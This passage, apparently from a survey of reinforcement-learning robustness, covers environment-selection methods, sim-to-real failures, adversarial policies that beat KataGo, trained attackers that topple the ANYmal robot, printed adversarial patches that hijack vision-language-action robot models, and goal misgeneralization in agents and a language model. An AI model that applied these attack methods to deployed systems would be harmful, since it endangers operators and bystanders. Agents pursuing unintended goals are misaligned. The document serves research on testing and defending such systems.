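4. It trains the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the goal is walled off, both agents score 0 and the generator gets no reward. Now suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, one long and one short. The antagonist scores 0.5 in the long maze and 0.9 in the short one, because faster solutions score higher, so the generator gets more reward from the short maze. It therefore tends to build the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

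Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist jointly do as well as possible. They don't prove that training reaches such an equilibrium. The estimate can also miss useful tasks, because a solvable maze scores 0, the same as an impossible one, if neither agent can solve it yet.

In the main experiment, agents that could see only a small area in front of them had to find a goal in a grid. The generator placed the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random placement and with a worst-case generator, then tested the agents in human-designed mazes. Each figure below covers ten trials for each of five training runs.

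| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case generator | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Randomly placed blocks rarely form long corridors, so agents trained on them had little practice with maze-like layouts. PAIRED's generator produced such layouts without being given a description of a maze. All three methods did well on simple layouts, so PAIRED's advantage appeared mainly on long routes.

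### Replaying and editing useful levels

Training a generator is difficult. Prioritized level replay (PLR), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a simpler approach that generates environments (called "levels" in this field) at random and reuses the most promising ones.

1. The program generates random levels, runs the agent on them and gives each a score.
2. It stores the levels with the highest scores.
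3. In later rounds it often trains the agent on stored levels instead of new ones. It favours levels with high scores and levels it hasn't used recently, whose scores may be out of date.
4. It updates the scores after each use.

In a variant called robust PLR, the agent never trains on the new random levels, only on the stored ones.

The score is meant to estimate regret. One version, called MaxMC, compares the agent's highest return so far on the level, $R_{\max}$, with the return $V(o_t)$ that the critic predicts from each observation:

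$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

If the agent once earned 0.9 and the critic now predicts 0.4 throughout, the score is 0.5, which suggests room for improvement. Another version of the score, positive value loss, measures how much better an episode went than the critic predicted and counts any shortfall as zero. One version of AdA's curriculum used a similar score.

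ACCEL (Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2022) adds editing to replay. It starts with easy levels, makes small random changes to those with high scores, and stores an edited level if it also scores highly. Many small edits can turn an open room into a maze. As *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) points out, the method assumes that regret changes gradually as the level changes. A single added block can break this assumption by sealing off the goal.

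### Do these scores find the right levels?

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the scores on a simulated wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those that a trained agent never solved to those that it always solved. They then compared each score with the level's learnability,

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0 for a level that the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 for one that it solves half the time.

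MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that many solved levels also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic predicts returns poorly because the robot sees so little of the map.

They also examined the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored during training. The agent already solved these levels 84–97% of the time on average, depending on the method and score, and their mean learnability was only 0.01–0.02. Much of the agent's practice was therefore on levels it had already mastered. This is better evidence for the criticism than the correlations, which are too weak to show that the scores track success closely.

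Their remedy, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success directly. In the navigation task, it tests the current policy on 5,000 random levels, trains on the 100 with the highest learnability for 50 updates, and then searches again. The selected levels had a mean learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59%. Lee and colleagues had used a similar rule to select ANYmal's terrain.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and ran the agent on them again. The methods had similar average success over all the navigation levels, but SFL did best on each agent's worst levels. SFL also beat PLR and random sampling in XLand-MiniGrid and in a four-robot version of the navigation task, where PLR and ACCEL did no better than random sampling.

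The problem seems to lie in the estimates of regret rather than in regret itself. A method that was given only solvable levels and preferred those with the lowest success rate matched SFL. When the levels included impossible ones, the same rule did poorly because it favoured them.

Dennis and colleagues' 0% result also understates how well random sampling can do. Rutherford and colleagues first tuned the learning algorithm for random sampling. They then used the same settings for every method and tuned only the parts specific to each. Most methods did about equally well on a set of hand-made grid mazes. This tuning may slightly favour random sampling, but it guards against comparing a new method with a badly tuned baseline.

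SFL needs extra simulation to try 5,000 levels, and its score applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. If a coin flip decided the outcome, $p(1-p)$ would stay at 0.25 even though the agent had nothing to learn.

Other researchers have since adopted learnability, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) instead propose a new estimate of regret. They agree that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and report that theirs works better, especially in large environments when they combine it with a new kind of generator.

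### A test on five simulated quadrupeds

Most of these comparisons used mazes or other two-dimensional tasks. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, describing each terrain with eight numbers, including its slope, stair height and gap width. They trained every method five times on each robot, with the same number of simulated steps per robot for all methods.

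The table shows success rates for two of the robots. An episode succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling. The random terrain in this test was at a quarter of full difficulty. The unfamiliar terrain consisted of regular stairs, slopes, trenches and other structures that weren't in training.

| How training chose terrain | Go1, random | Go1, unfamiliar | Barkour, random | Barkour, unfamiliar |
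|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, full difficulty | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
| At random, one tenth of full difficulty | 62% | 39% | 60% | 28% |
| At random, mixed difficulty | 61% | 43% | 36% | 34% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62% | 46% | 60% | 43% |
| PLR | 46% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| PLR with learnability scores | 45% | 41% | 31% | 45% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 45% | 55% | 38% |
| PAIRED | 29% | 37% | 23% | 27% |

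PLR beat full-difficulty random sampling on both robots, but making the random terrain easier helped more on the random test. ACCEL starts with easy terrain, so some of its advantage over PLR probably comes from the easy start rather than its choice of levels. The test also favoured easy training because its terrain was fairly easy. However, full-difficulty random sampling was never among the best methods, even when tested at full difficulty, the conditions it had trained on. Its ranges were apparently too hard to learn from at first.

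Choosing terrain according to the robot's progress helped more on unfamiliar ground. On Barkour, the simple rule that raised the difficulty after success reached 43%, compared with 28% for training only on easy terrain. That rule was among the best methods in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test, ACCEL in 11, and full-difficulty random sampling in none. Gilewicz and colleagues counted a method among the best if its score wasn't significantly below the top score, so a method with very erratic results could qualify.

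No method did best everywhere. On Spot, all 14 methods scored within four percentage points of one another on the easier random terrain. PAIRED did poorly on most robots, although its antagonist doubled the amount of simulation. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) had reported fixes that made PAIRED comparable to the replay methods in mazes, car racing and a two-dimensional walking task. One of those fixes trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. On the quadrupeds, it changed success on the easier random terrain by at most 1.3 percentage points. Training the two agents to imitate each other gave the best results on Spot but failed almost completely on another robot, Go2.

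The comparison doesn't fully test SFL, because Gilewicz and colleagues used SFL's score with PLR's buffer instead of running SFL's regular search through thousands of new levels. Training on Go1 and Barkour also stopped while performance was still improving, so longer runs could change the ranking.

### What about real robots?

Whether these methods help on a real robot remains an open question. The experiments with EPOpt, robust adversarial training, PAIRED, SFL and the five quadrupeds all took place in simulation. Rutherford and colleagues didn't test their navigation policies on real robots, but they expect the policies to transfer because another team had moved a policy from a similar simulator to real robots.

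Simpler rules for adjusting difficulty are common in training for real robots. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) moves a simulated robot to harder terrain when it earns 80% of the maximum reward for following speed commands, and to easier terrain when it earns less than 25%. A system's success doesn't show how much such a rule contributed to it.

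OpenAI's block-turning experiment is closer to a direct test. After equal training, automatic domain randomization beat manually set ranges on the real robot hand. But that method still draws most parameters at random and doesn't search for the environments where the policy does worst. In the same team's simulated tests, training with an adversary worked less well than training with random disturbances.

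## Why do agents trained on great variety still break?

A policy trained in many simulated worlds can still fail in a situation that the simulator cannot produce, or in one that it could have produced but almost never did. Developers have to add the missing effect to the simulator in the first case, and in the second they have to find the rare situation and make it common in training.

### Effects that no parameter can produce

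A robot might be trained in simulation to drag a cable across a workshop. The simulated cable slides with some friction, and pulling harder always moves it, so training with a wider range of friction teaches the policy to pull harder when the cable resists. If the real cable snags on a table leg, pulling harder makes the snag worse. The robot should back up and go around, but varying the friction gives it no practice at that.

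The TOCABI study, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, makes the point mathematically. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding an extra torque at the joints:

$$M\ddot q + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\, p)$$

The terms on the left are the standard simulator's inertia, velocity effects, gravity and contact, and $\ddot q$ is the joints' acceleration. The extra torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ depends on the robot's state $s$ and the randomized parameters $p$. Randomization can produce only the torques that correspond to some value of $p$, and according to the study, transfer requires the real mismatch to be one of them. This requirement is a little too strict, since a policy can also tolerate a mismatch that doesn't affect what it does.

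Randomizing joint friction over a wide range can still leave out how a real joint behaves. Suppose the simulator makes friction proportional to speed, with coefficient $b$. Friction often drops once a joint gets going, so a real joint might resist with 3 newton-metres at 0.1 radians per second and only 2 at 1 radian per second. Matching the slow measurement needs $b = 30$, and matching the fast one needs $b = 2$. A range from 2 to 30 includes both values, but each episode uses only one, so the policy never trains on a joint whose resistance falls as it speeds up.

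OpenAI's 2018 policy for a robot hand did far worse when training left out delays, play in the motors and other such effects, even though masses and friction still varied. OpenAI didn't test whether varying masses and friction more widely could have made up the difference. It came closer to testing this in 2019, when correcting and recalibrating the simulated finger joints helped even though the ranges were already wide.

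Someone has to write code for each effect missing from a simulator before the program can randomize that effect's strength. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020) lists five effects added for a robot hand, including wind and a cube that sometimes doesn't move, as if stuck between the fingers.

Engineers may know that a simulator's physics is wrong without knowing how. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that system identification may not work in this case, for example when the simulator treats a flexible object as rigid. They suggest training a network on real recordings to correct the simulator's predictions, as other researchers have done for the aerodynamic forces on fast quadrotors. This correction can't help with a problem that never occurred during the recordings.

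### Random forces as a stand-in

An easier approach is to push the simulated robot at random and hope that a policy able to handle the pushes will also handle whatever the simulator leaves out. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested this on a real Sawyer arm. The tasks were reaching a point, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a cardboard plate to slide a puck to a target. The table shows successes for policies without memory.

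| Training in simulation | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Randomized parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 |
| Random forces only | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 |

Random forces were also much easier to set up. They had 7 to 13 parameters, which took a few hours to tune, while the randomized simulators had 31 to 67, which took days.

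The pushing result is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that random forces covered more real-world conditions. The policy trained with randomized parameters succeeded in only 55% of its own simulated pushing trials, compared with 100% for the one trained with random forces, so much of its poor performance came from not having learned the task. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than the alternatives.

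Training with random forces worked poorly for sliding, where the policy succeeded in one of seven trials and dropped the puck off the plate in four. The forces average zero and change at every step, so they largely cancel out. Over 100 steps, the average push is typically a tenth as strong as a single one. By contrast, a taut cable pulls in the same direction the whole time. Random forces also contain nothing lasting for a policy with memory to identify. Policies with memory did poorly here, though they did little better with randomized parameters.

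The TOCABI study replaces the forces with a small neural network that turns the robot's current state into extra joint torques. It gives the network new random weights in every episode, much as OpenAI did for its hand. Within an episode, the same state always produces the same disturbance, so a joint can be stiff in one position throughout. The study reports better robustness than with parameter randomization, both in simulation and on the real humanoid. But the disturbance has a fixed maximum and depends only on the current state, so it can't reproduce the pull of a snagged cable, which depends on the path the robot took to reach that state.

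### A Go program that loses to weak players

A program can simulate the rules of the board game Go exactly, so missing physics can't explain failures there. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In principle, it could have encountered any legal position in training.

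Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat KataGo. The attacker started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It faced early versions first, then later ones, which also searched more deeply before each move. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but couldn't inspect the weights.

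Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked early passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, found a better trick. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often predicts that it is over 99% likely to win until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won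 72% of 50 games.

Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. People can copy its trick because it is a general plan that doesn't require out-calculating KataGo or memorizing exact moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used it against several other Go programs.

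Self-play probably explains why KataGo never learned to avoid the trap. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, neither side tries to capture one, and no game corrects the mistake. Wang and colleagues know of no one who had used the trap before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and studying with it since 2019.

### Defending KataGo

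In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could hardly win a game. After further training against the new versions, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, which can compare distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this makes the network misjudge large rings of stones.

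| Defence | Attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
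| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under those rules. The other attacks all used rings of stones.

The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. But Tseng and colleagues found that each defence worked mainly against the attacks used in its training. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to stop. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring rather than the general rule that a surrounded ring can be captured.

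The transformer of Raventós and colleagues similarly specialized in its training tasks when there were few of them. Nine attackers may be too few. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. Training the attackers in the nine-round defence took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

Attempts since then haven't solved the problem. KataGo's developers added positions from two of the new attacks, including the gift attack, in February 2024, yet the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to the larger ring. Another team's network, part convolutional and part transformer, handled a set of ring positions better but was still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent plays badly, without having to train an attacker.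 That could make a large collection easier to build.

### Making a walking robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, applied the same idea to ANYmal, the four-legged robot. They first attacked a simple blind policy in simulation, pushing the robot's body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. Four kinds of standard test, including random pushes and sudden impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but a trained attacker with the same maximum force made the robot fall every time.

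Adding random pushes of up to 100 newtons to the training helped, but an attacker limited to 100 newtons still made the robot fall. The policy could have encountered any one of these pushes in training, but it hadn't encountered them in that sequence. If a fall takes ten pushes in a row, each within a particular quarter of all directions, random pushes will produce such a sequence about once in a million attempts.

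The attacker, with weights $\theta$, maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta^i \rVert_\infty$$

The attacker lost a point for every step the robot stayed up and earned a small reward $r^{\text{aux}}$ for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its joints. The last term penalizes large weights in the attacker's layers $\theta^i$, which keeps the disturbances smooth. Without this term, the attacker switched abruptly between extremes, which real disturbances rarely do. An attacker given the negative of the robot's own reward made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall.

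The harder target was Miki and colleagues' policy, which had controlled a robot as it walked up a mountain. The attacker could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, shift the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. None of these alone was enough to unbalance the robot, but any two together were. Using only commands and tilt errors, the attacker made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, and the researchers stopped the test before the robot hit the floor. Tilt errors of up to 2 degrees weren't enough, but in ordinary indoor walking the robot's estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees.

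People were much worse than trained attackers at finding these weaknesses. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the simulated blind robot using joysticks. Three succeeded, and the quickest took 4 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a comparable trained attacker.

Retraining helped more than it had in Go. Shi and colleagues trained Miki's policy further, replacing the usual random disturbances with the attacker 5% of the time. New attackers then failed to make the robot fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. The retrained policy followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

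The attacker controlled only a few numbers within narrow limits, so there may have been fewer weaknesses left to find than in Go. But a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one, and Shi and colleagues don't guarantee that none exists. They also didn't attack the robot's terrain map, whose 208 height measurements would give an attacker far more values to change. In a simpler test, a robot retrained against pushes from one side still fell when a new attacker pushed from the other.

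Too much training against an attacker can make a robot overcautious. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoids this way, therefore lets the attacker strike only when a disturbance would do the most harm.

### Printed patches and robot foundation models

Most of the recent attacks on robots target vision-language-action models like the one in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The attacker optimizes a pattern on a computer, prints it and puts it where the camera will see it. A program that draws random textures has practically no chance of producing the same pattern.

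*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested such a patch on a real robot, with 50 trials per condition. The robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. The attack needed some access to the model's internal signals and a short recording of the robot at work.

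Part of such a drop may come from the mere presence of a new object, which can block the view or distract the policy. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this in simulation with OpenVLA, an open model. The model failed 23.5% of the time without a patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch, and 86% with an optimized one, so most of the increase came from the optimized pattern. The attacker did not need access to the model's internals. On a real Franka arm, showing the camera a printed patch made the arm move to a position chosen by the attacker and stay there until someone removed the patch, after which it resumed its task.

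*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out, however, that a robot may be unable to finish its task even after the patch has gone, because a wrong movement changes the scene. A patch detector could raise the alarm too late, for example after a cup has fallen to the floor.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that under attack OpenVLA's attention repeatedly collapsed onto the patch, and it proposes further training as a defence. The experience with KataGo suggests testing any such defence against new patches made to beat it. *CertVLA* (2026) instead tries to prove, for each successful run, that no patch within a certain size limit could have made the robot fail. Such a proof covers every patch within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet.

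### When is it enough that failures are rare?

One objection is that nobody attacks most robots. Shi and colleagues say that Miki's policy rarely fails in the real world, and their attack needed bad commands and sensor errors in a particular order. KataGo remains useful too. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to measure how tense positions are in games where nobody was trying to build a trap, and the results barely changed when the researchers varied how far it searched.

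The reply is good enough when no one gains from causing a failure, a failure does little harm, and the system doesn't run very often. A player reviewing games with KataGo is hardly harmed if it occasionally misjudges a ring of stones. A research robot that falls on a hiking trail also does little harm if someone is nearby to pick it up.

Passing ordinary tests is less reassuring for a large fleet. A robot that never falls in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 robots that each made 100 such walks a day would fall a total of 300 times a day, even with no attacker. Ruling this out takes many more ordinary trials, and more still if a falling robot could land on someone.

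The average failure rate is a poor guide to how a system will perform when somebody wants it to fail. An attacker can choose a rare situation in which the system fails and repeat it, and a trick that works on one robot will probably work on every robot running the same policy. Any passer-by can approach a delivery robot with a printed sticker, so the robot needs to have withstood attacks from people who knew exactly how its defences worked.

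## Why can a capable agent pursue the wrong goal in a new environment?

KataGo lost its rings of stones and ANYmal fell because each lacked a skill that the situation required. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something its designers didn't want. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways.

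The agent, MEDAL-ADR, moves around a simulated 3D landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and receives its past rewards as an input. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still steered around obstacles well, but it kept following the partner and losing reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse.

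The reward was correct throughout, since training never rewarded the agent for following anyone. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from reward misspecification, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues use "goal" only to describe behaviour, without claiming that the system represents a goal internally. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its actions fit some other task.

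Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a statistical test. They compare how well two explanations account for a trajectory $\tau$, one in which the policy pursues some reward function $R$ and one in which it follows a rule $d$ with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

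Here $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each reward function or rule. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average. In a small grid world, scripted paths that headed for the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed under this test, while paths that mostly wandered had about 7%. The sums are too large to compute in most environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition does not specify how low the reward must be.

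### When more data can't tell two goals apart

Suppose an agent plays a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Let $R$ be the intended reward for touching the coin, and $\tilde R$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Every possible sequence of moves in training earns the same under both. If $D_n$ is the record of $n$ training episodes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid D_n)}{P(\tilde R \mid D_n)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\tilde R)} \cdot \frac{P(D_n \mid R)}{P(D_n \mid \tilde R)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\tilde R)}$$

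The last fraction is 1 for every $n$, so the data never change the odds. Thousands of new backgrounds, monsters and layouts make no difference as long as the coin stays at the end of the level. A single episode in which the agent touches a coin in the middle of a level and receives the reward would rule out $\tilde R$, because $\tilde R$ assigns no reward there.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, although it doesn't calculate these odds. It receives identical data whichever goal the designer had in mind, so with the same random seed it produces the same policy. If the two goals require different behaviour in a new level, that policy must fall short on at least one of them. Which one depends on the inductive bias, meaning what the network and training algorithm learn most easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma that training which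 leaves the goal ambiguous may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues tested this with modified games from Procgen, a collection built to study generalization, in which a program generates the levels. They trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

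The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing it in more levels helped further. In a variation of the experiment, Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of every training level. Their agents then found coins anywhere in a level.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was placed at random within a small region around the corner during training, agents still relied on its usual location. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

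In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent couldn't use location as a cue. The test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward didn't specify which. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied the same choice after randomizing the maze's layout, its size, the background textures and the target's position, but the goal was still ambiguous between colour and shape.

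The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in its on-screen inventory.

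Researchers can easily misidentify what an agent has learned. In CoinRun, the critic, which predicts future reward, gave high values near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned about the coin.

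### The same failure without reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues found the sphere-following behaviour in an existing agent, but they designed many of their other examples to produce the failure. In one, an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. When the agent trained on 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, so it collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then experienced levels without monsters.

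Another example involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns, such as $j$ and $o$ in $j + o - 6$, before answering. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, which has none, it often asked "What's 6?" first, although the researchers had told it to answer once it knew all the values. Every sample dialogue had contained a question, so the samples didn't show whether asking was part of the task or only a way to get missing values. A commenter on *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a post about the paper, found it awkward to say a language model had goals here and called the mistake faulty pattern-matching. Under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, the mistake can be both faulty pattern-matching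 and goal misgeneralization.

A program can learn the wrong goal even without a neural network. In a worked example, a program learns how Alice books flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. In both training examples, she takes the only non-stop flight. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 reproduce those choices equally well. Given a choice of non-stop flights, a program with those weights would book an expensive night flight over a cheap daytime one.

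Image classifiers make similar mistakes. One system for diagnosing skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another classifier, which researchers deliberately trained on pictures of wolves in snow, labelled animals as wolves whenever there was snow. The older term "spurious correlation" already describes these mistakes, so calling them failures of "goals" adds little. The distinction matters more for agents, because they can take many competent steps towards the wrong result.

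### Why rare counterexamples may have little effect

A few training levels with a moved coin may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal, even if one such level is enough to separate the goals logically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the unintended goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one.

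Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall in training is at most $\alpha$. In practice, training stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it could stop at this one. If a share $\beta$ of the levels after training are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than $C$ in each, its average shortfall there exceeds $\beta C$.

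With $\alpha = 0.001$, for example, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.001 in training. The same policy loses more than 0.8 if every later level is a distinguishing one where ignoring the cheese means losing that much. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how often it does.

Selecting levels for high regret gives these rare levels more weight. A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, but a lot when the cheese is elsewhere, because a better policy would have collected it. The selection program should therefore keep presenting levels where the cheese is away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for cheese.

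Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average under any mixture of levels:

$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda) - V(\pi; \Lambda) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every distribution } \Lambda$$

where $V$ is the average intended return. They assume that the policy observes the whole level, so that one policy could in principle have zero regret everywhere. The result then follows almost directly from the definition. It also assumes more successful training than the theorem about averages does, since being within 0.01 of the best result in every level is much harder than being within 0.01 on average. The important question is whether any practical method gets close.

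### How well did regret-based selection work?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games in which a mouse searches a small maze. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and touching the dish ends the episode. The third is a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared random sampling with PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them.

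Random sampling failed in the corner and key games until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, whereas 1% was enough in the dish game and 2% helped a lot in CoinRun. A lack of examples doesn't explain the failures. Training on the corner game involved about 6,100 updates with 256 parallel simulations, so if each simulation had a new level at each update, a 1% share would have meant more than 15,000 distinguishing levels.

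All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game at a 1% share, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a graph algorithm calculated by solving each maze. This combination worked in all three games at every share above zero, even 0.001%.

The methods that chose levels by regret took about twice as long to run, because they played extra episodes to score levels. But extra training doesn't seem to explain their advantage. In the dish game, random sampling still did worse at the lowest shares after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

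The dish game also shows the influence of inductive bias. The mouse's input repeated the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one. When both had one layer, even random sampling was fairly robust at low shares. The researchers added the extra layers to encourage the failure, so the exact thresholds apply to these games and not to agents in general.

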